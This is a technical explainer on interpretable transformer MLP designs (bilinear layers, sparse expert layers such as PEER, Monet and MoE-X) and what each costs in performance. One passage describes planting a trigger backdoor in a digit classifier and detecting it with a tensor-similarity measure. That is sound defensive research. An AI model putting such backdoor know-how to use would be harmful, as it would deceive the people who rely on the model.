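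In a transformer, attention layers sit between the MLP blocks, and standard attention uses a softmax, which is not a polynomial. The exact algebra therefore applies only within each MLP block. Sharkey went slightly further for a one-layer transformer by treating the attention pattern on a given text as fixed. The input to the MLP block is then the token's own embedding plus the output of each attention head, and the bilinear layer multiplies these terms in pairs. With eight heads there are nine terms, which give 81 products, such as the token's embedding with the output of head 3. He left the lengthy derivations for deeper models to the reader.

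Dooms and colleagues showed how to analyse a stack of bilinear layers as a whole without building the giant table. Their algorithm first works from input to output, rewriting each layer so that its output coordinates no longer overlap and moving the leftover factors into the next layer. It then works back from output to input, calculating how strongly the layers above respond to each direction in a layer's output, and can remove directions with little influence. The running time grows linearly with the number of layers and with the fourth power of their width.

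Analyzing the layers together can give a much simpler description than analyzing them separately. In a three-layer classifier of house numbers, the connections between layers appeared to use between 83 and 229 dimensions when each layer was decomposed separately, but only 2 to 13 when the whole network was analyzed. A direction can have large weights in one layer and still be irrelevant because later layers don't use it. The first two layers were also almost linear, since about 90% of their weight was in interactions with the constant input. The network's computation was thus much simpler than its theoretical degree of eight suggests. But the model was small, and the algorithm guarantees a limit on the error in the network's tensor, not on the increase in its loss. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models with complex interactions between layers to be harder to interpret.

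### Comparing whole networks

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use the same layer-by-layer approach to measure whether two networks compute the same function. They call the measure tensor similarity. It extends cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors, to the tensors of entire networks:

sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / √(⟨A, A⟩ ⟨B, B⟩)

Here ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, after symmetrising. To get it without writing out the tensors, they start with the identity matrix as G and update it once per layer:

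G ← P_A [(W_A G W_Bᵀ) ⊙ (V_A G V_Bᵀ) + (W_A G V_Bᵀ) ⊙ (V_A G W_Bᵀ)] P_Bᵀ

The sum of the diagonal entries of the final G is the inner product, up to a constant factor that cancels in the score. The second term inside the brackets accounts for the symmetry between w and v. For example, let A be the unit from before, with w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), and let B be the same unit with w and v swapped. Comparing the weights directly would give a similarity of 0, even though both units compute x₁x₂. In the formula, the first term is 0 but the second is 1, so the similarity is correctly 1.

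A score of 1 guarantees that the two functions are identical up to a positive factor. For a single layer, the converse also holds. Symmetrising the whole tensor of a deeper network would take too much computation, so Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues symmetrise each layer separately. As a result, two deeper networks can compute the same function and still get a low score. For example, suppose one network computes x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ in its first layer and multiplies them in its second, while another starts with x₁x₃ and x₂x₄. Both compute x₁x₂x₃x₄, but their score is 0.

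The measure also doesn't depend on a choice of test data. For a single layer, the version Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use corresponds to comparing outputs over all inputs from a normal distribution. They tested it on a one-layer digit classifier, which they trained to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. After training, it did so for 96% of such images. They then measured how sharply several methods separated versions of the model from before and after this training. Comparing outputs on clean images gave a gap of 0.09, and comparing raw weights gave 0.15. Tensor similarity gave 0.24, or 0.43 when restricted to the output for the digit 9. Comparing outputs on images with the diamond gave the largest gap, 0.62, but that requires already knowing the trigger.

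A similarity score can show that something changed and in which output, but not how. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments demonstrate detecting changes better than tracing them to particular components. To apply the measure to a transformer, they have to replace softmax attention with a bilinear version, which multiplies two attention patterns and makes each attention layer a polynomial of degree five. Their only language model had two such layers and about 2.9 million parameters. Tensor similarity showed distinct phases in its training that the other measures mostly blurred, but the model had no MLP blocks.

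## The algebra of sparse expert layers: from a few large experts to hundreds of thousands of small ones

SoLU and bilinear layers change what an MLP block does with its hidden numbers. A mixture of experts (MoE) layer has many small MLPs and a router that selects which of their hidden numbers the model uses on each token. Developers mostly use MoE layers for efficiency, but the algebra also gives a reason to expect neurons that are easier to interpret.

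### Experts and router

Let each expert be a small MLP with m neurons, leaving out biases:

Eᵢ(x) = Vᵢ σ(Uᵢx)

The router is a matrix R with one row per expert, so that Rx contains one score for each. The layer keeps the k highest scores, turns them into fractions with a softmax, and sets the rest to zero. With g₁, …, g_N as the resulting weights, the layer computes a weighted sum:

g = softmax(top-k(Rx))

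MoE(x) = g₁E₁(x) + g₂E₂(x) + … + g_N E_N(x)

For example, if k is 2 and four experts have scores of 2, 0, 1 and −1, the weights are 0.73, 0, 0.27 and 0. The model can then skip the second and fourth experts.

A router can send most tokens to the same few experts, which leaves the others untrained. Developers therefore usually add a load-balancing loss that penalises uneven use. Balancing limits how specialised experts can be when there are only a few of them. If a layer has eight experts, uses two per token and balances them perfectly, each expert processes a quarter of all tokens, so none can be reserved for something as rare as chess commentary.

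### One wide hidden layer, mostly zeros

An MoE layer is equivalent to a single wide MLP with a sparse hidden layer, as Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, show. Each weight gᵢ is a single number, so we can move it past the matrix Vᵢ and apply it to the expert's neurons instead:

gᵢVᵢσ(Uᵢx) = Vᵢ(gᵢσ(Uᵢx))

Now we put the matrices V₁, …, V_N side by side to form one wide matrix V, and stack the weighted hidden vectors into one long vector z:

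z = (g₁σ(U₁x), g₂σ(U₂x), …, g_Nσ(U_Nx))

MoE(x) = Vz

Suppose each of the four experts above has two neurons. If the first expert's neurons have values (3, 0) and the third's have (1, 2), then z = (2.19, 0, 0, 0, 0.27, 0.54, 0, 0). In a layer with eight experts of 2,048 neurons each, at least three quarters of z's 16,384 entries are zero if two experts are active.

Width and sparsity should both reduce the need for superposition. A wider layer can give more features a neuron of their own. When activations are sparse, few neurons contribute to the output on any one token, so features have fewer chances to interfere. Yang and colleagues found that both properties helped in small chess-playing models, although the sparsest models weren't always the clearest.

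However, a reduced need for superposition doesn't guarantee monosemantic neurons. If a language has more features than the wide layer has neurons, training may still pack several features into each neuron. Bricken and colleagues argue that cross-entropy loss can favour polysemantic neurons even without superposition, and their argument also applies here.

Unlike in an ordinary MLP, all the neurons of an expert in the wide MLP also switch off together. A zero in z can mean that a feature is absent or just that the router picked other experts. If one expert has a neuron for Korean text and the router sends a Korean sentence elsewhere, the neuron is zero. Several experts may need their own copy of the neuron for the layer to respond to Korean wherever it occurs.

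### Choosing the experts with the fewest active neurons

Yang and colleagues point out that this rewriting leaves two problems unsolved. Each active expert is still dense inside, so its neurons can be as polysemantic as those of an ordinary MLP. The router also learns whatever grouping of tokens reduces the loss, and people may not be able to understand that grouping.

Their own design, MoE-X, keeps a small number of large experts and addresses both problems by making the experts sparse. It first replaces GeLU with ReLU. In a chess model with two of eight experts active, about 4,091 of the 4,096 neurons in use were nonzero under GeLU, compared with about 313 under ReLU with an ordinary router. These counts exaggerate the difference, because GeLU makes negative inputs small without setting them to exactly zero.

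MoE-X then replaces the router with an estimate of how many neurons each expert would activate. Counting them directly would mean running every expert, which defeats the purpose of the layer. The estimate instead treats an expert's input weights as random draws. For input coordinate i, let μᵢ be the average of the weights that the expert's neurons put on it, and τᵢ their standard deviation. If the weights follow a normal distribution, so does a neuron's value before ReLU, with mean M and standard deviation T:

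M = Σ μᵢxᵢ

T² = Σ τᵢ²xᵢ²

The probability that a neuron is active is then Φ(M/T), where Φ(t) is the probability that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below t. An expert with m neurons should have about m · Φ(M/T) active ones. The router gives each expert the score

−erf(M / (√2 T)) = 1 − 2Φ(M/T)

and applies top-k and softmax as before. (The error function erf is a rescaled version of Φ.)

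For example, if the input is (3, 4) and two experts have τᵢ = 1 everywhere, then T = 5 for both. The first expert, with average weights (−0.5, 0), has M = −1.5 and should activate 38% of its neurons. The second, with average weights (−1, −0.5), has M = −5 and should activate 16%. Their scores are 0.24 and 0.68, so if the layer uses both, the sparser expert gets a weight of 0.61.

The estimate seems to work despite its crude assumption. Across 5,000 sentences, the router's scores had a correlation stronger than −0.95 with the number of neurons the experts activated. Because the scores depend on the experts' own weights, training can also raise an expert's score by making it sparser. The number of active neurons fell from about 313 to 166, or 1% of the layer's neurons. The paper's formulas for implementing the router puzzlingly omit a square root and divide M by T² instead of T. If the code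 does the same, it will sometimes rank experts wrongly. For example, an expert with M = −5 and T = 2 should be sparser than one with M = −2 and T = 1, but dividing by T² reverses the order.

More fundamentally, sparse activations don't stop several features from sharing one neuron, a problem SoLU has too. An expert may also have few active neurons because it has learned nothing relevant to the token. Only the ordinary training loss discourages the router from choosing such an expert.

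### A million single neurons

A more radical way to avoid dense experts is to shrink each expert to one neuron. Xu Owen He (2024), in *Mixture of A Million Experts*, did this in a layer called PEER (parameter efficient expert retrieval). Each expert has one vector uᵢ for its input and one vector vᵢ for its output:

Eᵢ(x) = σ(uᵢ·x) vᵢ

The motive was performance. Krajewski and colleagues had fitted a scaling law to MoE models, which predicts the loss as

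loss = c + (a + b/G^γ)/P^α + e/D^β

Here P is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and G is the number of experts active per token. The other letters are fitted constants. A higher G lowers the loss, but the compute needed to run the model depends mainly on how many parameters are active. To raise G without using more compute, we have to make the experts smaller. If we also keep P fixed, doubling G halves the size of each expert and doubles their total number, up to the limit where each expert is a single neuron.

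Finding the right experts is difficult because an ordinary router would have to compute a million scores for every token. PEER avoids this with product keys, a technique from earlier work on memory layers. Each expert's key, the vector that determines its score, consists of two halves. The first half comes from a list of 1,024 vectors and the second from another list of 1,024, which gives 1,024² = 1,048,576 combinations. The router turns x into a query vector, splits it in two, and compares each half with the vectors in the matching list. An expert's score is the sum of the scores for its key's two halves.

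Suppose each list has only three vectors. The half-scores are 5, 2 and 0 for the first list and 4, 1 and 2 for the second:

| | A (4) | B (1) | C (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 (5)** | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| **2 (2)** | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| **3 (0)** | 4 | 1 | 2 |

To find the two best experts, the router takes the two best entries from each list, 1 and 2 from the first and A and C from the second. It adds scores for only the four combinations of these entries and picks 1A and 1C. This never misses a better expert, because if an expert's first half is not among the k best, at least k other experts combine a better first half with the same second half.

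PEER runs this search eight times in parallel over the same pool of experts, with a different query each time, and keeps 16 experts from each search. Each search, or head, needs 2,048 comparisons of half-vectors and 256 sums instead of about a million comparisons of full vectors. The layer in effect assembles a new MLP of 128 neurons for every token. If it used all experts equally, each would be active on about one token in 8,192, so a single expert could in principle specialise in something quite rare. Nearly all of the million experts were active at least once on a validation set, but their use was uneven.

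This requires a very large number of parameters. With a residual stream of width 2,048, a million pairs of input and output vectors contain 4.3 billion numbers, 128 times as many as an ordinary MLP block of that width. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) calculate in *MONET* that using such layers throughout a model with 1.3 billion active parameters would add 103 billion parameters. In He's experiments, PEER replaced only the middle MLP block, so even if all its experts were readable, ordinary neurons would still do most of the model's MLP computation.

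### Removing the nonlinearity from the neurons

Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, replaced every MLP block with a variant of PEER called sgatlin, short for sparsely gated linear neurons. It has 16 channels, which are like PEER's heads except that each has its own pool of neurons. All channels share one query, q = W_query x, with 128 entries. In channel c, a matrix turns the query into two lists of half-scores, and the layer selects the eight neurons with the highest sums, as in PEER. The output is

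sgatlin(x) = Σ_c Σᵢ g_{c,i} (w_in,c,i · x) w_out,c,i

where the inner sum covers only the eight selected neurons, and g_{c,i} is the score of neuron i.

The formula has no activation function, and the scores don't pass through a softmax. The only nonlinear steps are the selection and the multiplication by the score. Adding an activation function made the language models worse. At one of the sizes Schug specifies, each channel has 10,000 neurons, so the layer uses 128 of 160,000 neurons, or 0.08%.

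Once we know the scores on a token, the layer is a linear map of rank at most 128, because each selected neuron contributes the rank-one matrix g · w_out w_inᵀ. Schug compares this to attention, which also applies a linear map once we know the attention pattern. If we fix the attention patterns, normalisation factors and sgatlin scores for a particular input, the transformer becomes one large linear map plus a constant, followed by the final softmax.

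However, this linear map describes the output at one input, and it can mislead about what would happen if the input changed. The score is itself a linear function of the input. We can write it as κ·x, where κ depends only on the router's weights. Each selected neuron therefore computes

(κ·x)(w_in·x) w_out

which is exactly a hidden unit of a bilinear layer. If κ·x is 2 and w_in·x is 3, their product is 6. Making the input 10% larger raises the product to 7.26, but the linear map with a fixed score predicts 6.6.

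While the selected neurons stay the same, sgatlin is thus a bilinear layer with 128 hidden units, and the interaction matrices from the previous section apply to it. Its vectors κ are more restricted than those of an ordinary bilinear layer, because they all lie in a 128-dimensional space and each is the sum of two shared parts. But sgatlin is more flexible in that it can give different outputs for x and −x, unlike a bilinear layer without biases. Reversing the sign of the input reverses the ranking of the scores, so sgatlin usually selects different neurons.

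This makes the selection the hard part to analyze. For a given token, we can list the 128 selected neurons and calculate exactly what each contributed. To find which other inputs would select the same neurons, we have to compare their scores with those of all the unselected neurons. The simple algebra holds within each region of input space where the selection stays the same, and there are enormously many such regions.

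### Experts composed of halves

Park and colleagues designed Monet to have a very large number of experts in every layer without PEER's billions of parameters. It applies the idea of product keys to the experts' weights as well as to their keys. Each layer has two sets of 512 partial experts each, and combining every member of one set with every member of the other gives 512² = 262,144 experts.

In the horizontal version, one half is the input side of an MLP and the other is the output side. Expert (i, j) computes

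Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

In the vertical version, each half has its own neurons, and each also produces one half of the output vector. With aᵢ for the neurons of the left half and bⱼ for those of the right half, and leaving out biases, the output is

first half of the output = V¹¹ᵢ aᵢ + V¹²ᵢ bⱼ

second half of the output = V²¹ⱼ aᵢ + V²²ⱼ bⱼ

The router gives each half a weight, pᵢ or qⱼ, and an expert's weight is the product pᵢqⱼ. PEER selects only the best combinations, but Monet uses all combinations of the halves it selects. If a head selects three input halves and four output halves, twelve experts are active.

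This makes the horizontal layer easy to compute. For one head, again without biases, the sum over all experts factorises:

Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢqⱼ Vⱼσ(Uᵢx) = (Σⱼ qⱼVⱼ)(Σᵢ pᵢσ(Uᵢx))

The model never needs to compute any of the 262,144 experts. It mixes the input halves, mixes the output halves, and applies one mixture to the other. Park and colleagues compute the neurons of all 512 input halves on every token and multiply most of them by zero, because current hardware is inefficient at picking out a different subset for each token. The sparsity is therefore meant to help people understand the model and doesn't save computation here.

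Two additional losses shape the router. The uniformity loss encourages equal use of the halves. For each list of 512 weights, this loss is the average of −log pᵢ. The formula works only for weights averaged over many tokens, because most weights on a single token are zero and −log 0 is infinite. The loss is smallest, at ln 512 or about 6.24, when all halves get the same share. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, it was 6.43 without the additional losses and 6.28 with the weighting that Park and colleagues chose.

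The ambiguity loss is 1 minus the largest weight in a list, averaged over lists and tokens. It encourages the router to concentrate on one half for each token. At the chosen weighting, the loss fell from 0.61 to 0.50, so the leading half still received only about 0.5 of the weight in its list on average. If this holds for both halves of the leading expert, that expert's weight is about 0.25, and the rest goes to other combinations.

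The router needs both losses. Suppose there are four halves and four equally common topics. If the router gives each half a weight of ¼ for every token, it uses the halves evenly, but none specialises, and the ambiguity loss is 0.75. If it sends each topic entirely to its own half, both losses are as low as possible. But they would be just as low if it sorted tokens into four equal groups at random. Neither loss depends on what the tokens in a group have in common, so any meaningful grouping has to come from the language modelling loss.

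### Are 262,144 experts separate units?

Each of Monet's experts shares its first half with 511 others and its second half with another 511. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, each expert has 16 neurons, so the 512 input halves of the horizontal version contain 8,192 neurons, as many as an ordinary MLP block of the same width.

| Layer with a stream of width 2,048 | Experts | Neurons with their own input weights | Parameters, without router and biases |
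|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MLP | none | 8,192 | 34 million |
| Monet | 262,144 | 8,192 | 34 million |
| PEER | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 4.3 billion |

Monet's experts share weights, and would need 17 billion parameters per layer if they didn't. The argument that a wide hidden layer reduces superposition doesn't carry over from PEER to Monet, because Monet has many more ways to combine its neurons but no more neurons to represent features.

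The router's weights are shared as well. Each head sets the weights of all 262,144 experts with 1,024 numbers. If it selects experts (1, A) and (2, B), it must also select (1, B) and (2, A). Suppose (1, A) seems to be about chemical compounds and (2, B) about American states. A text that activates both in the same head also activates (1, B) and (2, A), even if their apparent topics are unrelated to the text.

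The horizontal version mixes the experts even further. The factorised formula adds the neurons of the selected input halves together before it applies the output halves. For example, the first neuron of half 1 and the first neuron of half 2 are added into the same slot, and the output halves receive only their weighted sum. We can still calculate each expert's contribution separately, but the model doesn't keep the contributions separate.

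PEER and sgatlin have a milder form of this problem. Their neurons have separate weights but share parts of their keys. In the table of nine experts above, the scores of 1A and 2C add up to 13, and so do those of 1C and 2A. The diagonally opposite pairs in any such rectangle have equal sums, whatever the query. If one head selects both 1A and 2C, at least one of 1C and 2A scores at least as high as the lower-scoring of the selected pair, so the head selects it too, except in a tie. Schug observed this effect in a small model trained on children's stories, where neurons with a shared half-key tended to be active together. Using different heads or channels can avoid the restriction, because each ranks the experts separately.

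Yang and colleagues suspect that such dependence between experts explains why PEER and Monet did worse than ordinary MoE layers in their chess tests, but the designs also differ in many other ways.

Monet's experts can be meaningful even though they share halves. An expert's weight is the product of the router's weights for its two halves, so it is high only when the router strongly selects both, which can happen on a much narrower set of texts than either half covers alone. A label such as "chemical compounds" can therefore accurately describe when a combination is active.

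It is weaker as a description of what the expert computes. We can switch off one expert by setting its weight to zero, but we can't retrain or edit its input half without changing 511 other experts. To understand the computation, it would make more sense to study what each of the 1,024 halves contributes across all its combinations. An expert's number is also ambiguous, because Park and colleagues reused the same routing for four layers at a time to save computation. "Expert 147,040 in group 5" refers to four experts with different weights, which are active together.

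### What builders report

Independent researchers have also built layers similar to PEER and Monet. Their reports are informal and lack controlled comparisons, but they describe practical problems that the algebra doesn't show.

One builder found that neither design handles attention sinks well. An attention sink is a token, often the first in the text, that receives much of the attention when no other token is relevant. The builder worked around this by adding a small ordinary MLP of width 128 next to the expert layer. Giving each layer 4 to 16 always-active experts also helped, but less. The added MLP reduces interpretability because training can move some computation from the experts into a dense block. To limit this, the builder used the same MLP weights in every layer.

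The same builder found that Monet trains better than PEER and attributed this to gradients reaching more of the weights. If so, Monet's experts are easier to train because they share weights, which also makes them hard to separate. It seems possible to convert a trained Monet model into a PEER model with more training. Storing PEER's weights as 4-bit integers reduced quality only slightly and made room for more experts in the same memory.

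Another group trained increasingly sparse MoE layers and was disappointed at first, because individual experts seemed to specialise only in things that ordinary clustering of the residual stream would also have found. This is less surprising because a router's scores are a linear function of the stream. The texts an expert typically receives may reveal more about how the stream is organised than about the expert. The group later found some difference. Experts specialised in more abstract functions, while information such as the language of the text stayed in the stream.

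The forum post *Interpretable by Construction* describes a model whose router first picks a pool of experts and then single-neuron experts within it. Without any labels, the pools came to specialise in areas such as code, biomedical text and academic citations. But the post states that monosemantic experts remain a goal, and that knowing when an expert is active is different from knowing what it computes. All the models had fewer than a billion parameters, and each training run took less than a day on one or two GPUs.

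A commenter on the post raised a problem that applies to any layer with several active experts. Two experts can encode three meanings if the pair (10, 0) stands for a dog, (0, 10) for a cat, and (10, 10) for a bird. Someone who studied only the first expert would see it respond to both dogs and birds, and would miss that the second expert distinguishes them. The commenter argued that training for ever lower loss encourages such codes, and suggested training the model to match the predictions of a larger one instead.

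The model in the post allows up to 12 active experts per layer on each token, which leaves room for many such combinations. The builder proposed to look for them by checking whether pairs of experts are active together more or less often than they would be if they were independent. This test alone would produce many false positives. Monosemantic experts for "chess" and "knight" would often be active together because the words occur together, and in PEER a shared half-key also makes experts more likely to be active together. Collecting the texts on which both experts are active and checking whether those texts share a meaning that neither expert has on its own would be more informative.

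## Matched training runs: what each redesign costs in performance

Readable blocks would be easy to build if performance didn't matter. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could replace any neural network with a linear regression, which people can understand but predicts badly. They also doubt that companies would adopt a dramatically more interpretable design if it needed millions of dollars of extra training to perform as well as an ordinary one.

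To measure how much a redesign reduces performance, researchers usually train two language models that differ only in their MLP blocks and compare their losses on new text. The loss, measured in nats, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is e raised to the loss, so 0.01 nats more loss means about 1% more perplexity. We can compare losses only on the same data, because some texts are much easier to predict than others.

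### What to hold equal

A plain MLP block and a gated one can't match in both hidden width and parameter count, because the plain block has two weight matrices and the gated block has three. With a residual stream of width 512 and 2,048 hidden units, the plain block has 2.1 million weights and the gated block has 3.1 million. To have the same number of parameters as the plain block, the gated block has to shrink to about 1,365 hidden units. If both kept 2,048, the gated block might do better simply because it was larger.

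Choosing an ordinary block to compare against is harder for expert layers, because they store more parameters than they use on each token. A layer with eight experts, two of them active, stores four times as many. Compared with an ordinary block as large as the two active experts, the expert layer does about the same amount of computation and usually predicts better, but it needs four times the memory. Compared with an ordinary block as large as all eight experts, it does a quarter of the computation and will probably predict worse.

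Researchers also have to choose whether to match models on data, compute or time. With equal data, both models process the same number of tokens. With equal compute, they perform the same number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), so a model that needs fewer operations per token can process more tokens. With equal time, the result also depends on how efficiently the hardware performs those operations. New designs tend to do badly here because nobody has written fast code for them yet.

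Finally, training depends on hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate. If developers have spent years tuning them for the ordinary design, using the same settings for both models favours the ordinary one.

### SoLU

Elhage and colleagues gave each SoLU model the same size and training settings as its baseline. Their pairs of models ranged from 1 layer and about 10 million parameters to 64 layers and about 50 billion. They converted differences in loss into equivalent differences in model size. For example, if ordinary models with 1 billion and 2 billion parameters had losses of 2.3 and 2.1, a SoLU model with 1 billion parameters and a loss of 2.1 would perform as well as an ordinary model twice its size.

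Without the extra LayerNorm, SoLU models performed like ordinary models that were 30–50% smaller, and the penalty was greater for larger models. With LayerNorm, every SoLU model performed like an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size, and the figure for the largest was 1.01. In most cases, a 5% difference in size changed the loss by about 0.01 nats, compared with total losses of 1.6 to 3 nats. At that rate, the penalty without LayerNorm was roughly 0.07 to 0.14 nats, so adding LayerNorm removed nearly all of it. Elhage and colleagues thought the remaining differences were probably noise.

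"Softmax Linear Units" also tested the models on seven sets of tasks, because a similar overall loss can hide a weakness in one area. SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, with no consistent pattern across the rest. We would expect a lower TriviaQA score if SoLU left less room for rare features, but one test out of seven is weak evidence.

SoLU's softmax slowed training by less than 1% with suitable GPU code. Neither architecture's hyperparameters were tuned for the comparison. The baseline's settings came from earlier work on ordinary transformers, so Elhage and colleagues argued that the results, if anything, underestimate SoLU's performance.

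The extra LayerNorm could be hiding some harm from SoLU, because the baselines lacked it and it might improve ordinary blocks too. Elhage and colleagues trained a 16-layer model with the LayerNorm and without SoLU, but they used it for rating neurons, and their published loss curves cover only SoLU models and baselines. The missing comparison matters for the theory that clearer neurons must reduce performance, because a baseline with the LayerNorm might have shown such a reduction, but not for a developer who would adopt both changes together.

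### Bilinear layers

Researchers had tested bilinear layers for performance before anyone proposed them for interpretability in transformers. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020), Shazeer trained models with different MLP blocks to fill in missing passages of web text. According to *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, all the gated blocks did better than the ungated ones, and the bilinear layer beat the original GLU, which has a sigmoid. Pearce and colleagues summarise Shazeer's results as showing that bilinear layers outperform ReLU blocks and are only slightly worse than SwiGLU.

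Pearce and colleagues ran their own comparison on six-layer models of about 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They included ReGLU, a gated block that uses ReLU. All three blocks have three matrices of the same size, so the models automatically have the same number of parameters.

| Held equal | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes over the data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
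| Training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

When trained on the same amount of data, the bilinear model had 1.6% higher perplexity than SwiGLU (3.81 against 3.75), and SwiGLU needed 6% fewer passes over the data to match the bilinear model's final loss. When trained for the same amount of time, SwiGLU's advantage disappeared because the bilinear model has no sigmoid to compute and so processes the data faster. The remaining gap of 0.001 is too small to interpret without repeated runs.

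Pearce and colleagues concluded that bilinear layers have little disadvantage when data is plentiful, but warned that more efficient code could change the result, for example by merging several operations into one step on the GPU. The time saved probably also depends on the model's width, d. A block computes one sigmoid per hidden unit, but the matrix multiplications for that unit take a number of operations proportional to d. Leaving out the sigmoid therefore saves a smaller share of the total time in a wider model. For large models, the comparison at equal data is probably the better guide.

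Riggs's experiments suggest that even the drop in performance at equal data may be small. He trained four models of about 500 million parameters on FineWeb, a dataset of web text, one for each combination of MLP block (SwiGLU or bilinear) and attention (softmax or bilinear). He compared how many batches each model needed to reach a loss of 3.0. With the same attention, models with SwiGLU and bilinear blocks needed about the same amount of data. The model with bilinear blocks and bilinear attention needed about 4% more data than the one with SwiGLU blocks and softmax attention, and the difference came from the attention.

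However, the 4% figure is uncertain. The models with bilinear attention had about 10% more parameters. Softmax attention also ran much faster because optimised code exists for it, and Riggs adjusted for this by assuming that every training step took equally long. In smaller models, around the size of GPT-2 small, the bilinear versions did much worse. Riggs thought this was more likely due to his training code, which other people had tuned for softmax attention at that size, than to a gap that shrinks with scale. He estimated that bilinear attention was somewhere between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention.

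In a later post, *If you're interpreting less than 1B parameter models you...*, Riggs estimated that transformers with both changes are "conservatively 90% as efficient" as normal ones. He added that he could not yet interpret such a model even at the size of GPT-2 small. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues, including Riggs, say the main limitation of their similarity measure is that it relies on such models. They say this matters most if the models can't match standard ones, but argue that bilinear models would still be useful for testing interpretability methods.

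### Converting a trained model

Developers may not have to train a bilinear model from scratch. Pearce and colleagues converted TinyLlama-1.1B, a model with 1.1 billion parameters and SwiGLU blocks, by gradually changing its activation function. As β in z · sigmoid(βz) falls from 1 to 0, SwiGLU turns into a bilinear layer:

| z | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.46 | 1 |
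| −2 | −0.24 | −0.54 | −1 |

The change matters most for negative values, which the gate nearly blocks at β = 1 but passes as strongly as positive ones at β = 0. A sudden switch would therefore feed the rest of the network many signals that were nearly absent during its earlier training. Pearce and colleagues instead lowered β steadily over 120 million tokens of continued training, then trained the bilinear model on another 280 million.

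As a control, they trained a second copy on the same FineWeb data with β fixed at 1, because TinyLlama had originally learned from other datasets and the change of data alone could have affected the loss. After 400 million tokens, the converted model's loss was about 0.05 nats higher than the control's, which means about 5% higher perplexity. If 0.01 nats corresponded to 5% of a model's size here too, as in the SoLU experiments, the conversion would be equivalent to shrinking TinyLlama by a little under a quarter.

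This performance drop is much larger than in models that were bilinear from the start, but the conversion used only 400 million tokens, about 0.013% of the 3 trillion in TinyLlama's original training. The gap was still narrowing when the conversion ended, and Pearce and colleagues had tried only one schedule, on a single GPU. They expected a better schedule and more training to reduce the drop.

Conversion could make bilinear analysis possible for many existing models, since SwiGLU is so common. But even at equal loss, the converted model might have learned to compute some things differently while β was changing, so people who want to understand the original would have to check that their findings also apply to it.

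### Expert layers

Park and colleagues trained Monet at three sizes, each alongside an ordinary model with the Llama architecture. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens. The table gives their average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests, with no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot).

| Parameters (Llama / Monet) | Llama | Monet, vertical | Monet, horizontal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770 million / 850 million | 0.463 | 0.453 | 0.446 |
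| 1.3 billion / 1.4 billion | 0.484 | 0.478 | 0.463 |
| 3.8 billion / 4.1 billion | 0.520 | 0.511 | 0.503 |

The vertical version of Monet scored between 0.6 and 1.0 percentage points below the baseline, although it had 8–10% more parameters. Random guessing would score about 32% on average, so the vertical version lost about 4–7% of the baseline's improvement over guessing. With five worked examples in the prompt, the deficit at the largest model size grew from 0.9 to 1.7 points. The horizontal version did worse than the vertical one throughout.

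The deficit also varied between tests. The vertical version scored below the baseline at every size on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. But it beat the baseline at the two larger sizes on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science. Small differences on single tests can easily be noise, so the averages are more reliable.

Park and colleagues also list OLMoE, an ordinary mixture of experts with 6.9 billion parameters, which scored 0.502 after its first 100 billion tokens. Monet scored 0.511 with only 4.1 billion parameters. But OLMoE uses only about 1.3 billion parameters on each token, and the Monet model closest to that size scored 0.478. Which design looks better therefore depends on whether we count all of OLMoE's parameters or only those it uses on each token. The training data and settings also differed, so neither comparison isolates the effect of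 the design.

Yang and colleagues compared MoE-X with GPT-2 and with an ordinary MoE model, the Switch Transformer, after training all of them on the same 10-billion-token sample of FineWeb. Lower perplexity is better:

| Test text | GPT-2 small | Switch small | MoE-X small | GPT-2 medium | Switch medium | MoE-X medium |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText | 22.83 | 18.36 | 19.42 | 17.19 | 15.43 | 14.78 |
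| LAMBADA | 32.71 | 27.63 | 28.11 | 24.31 | 20.82 | 21.34 |
| WikiText-103 | 49.89 | 45.22 | 43.80 | 37.87 | 35.41 | 35.01 |
| WikiText-2 | 44.36 | 38.90 | 42.58 | 35.70 | 34.71 | 35.16 |

MoE-X beat GPT-2 on every text, but this is weak evidence about how much making experts sparse hurts performance, because MoE-X uses more parameters. The small MoE-X model uses 180 million per token, against 124 million in GPT-2 small, and the medium model uses 555 million, against 354 million in GPT-2 medium. The MoE-X models also store far more parameters than they use for each token.

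The Switch Transformer is a fairer baseline because it has the same numbers of total and active experts as MoE-X. It did better than MoE-X in five of the eight comparisons and worse in three. On OpenWebText, MoE-X had 6% higher perplexity at the small size and 4% lower perplexity at the medium size. The redesign may therefore reduce performance modestly or not at all, and two sizes are too few to tell whether the loss disappears as models grow.

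Schug held compute equal when testing sgatlin, the layer of sparsely selected linear neurons, using four budgets from 10¹⁷ to 6 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. For each budget and type of block, Schug trained models of several sizes and adjusted the number of training tokens so that every run used the whole budget. This is fairer than comparing all designs at one size, because sparse models tend to do best at larger sizes than dense ones.

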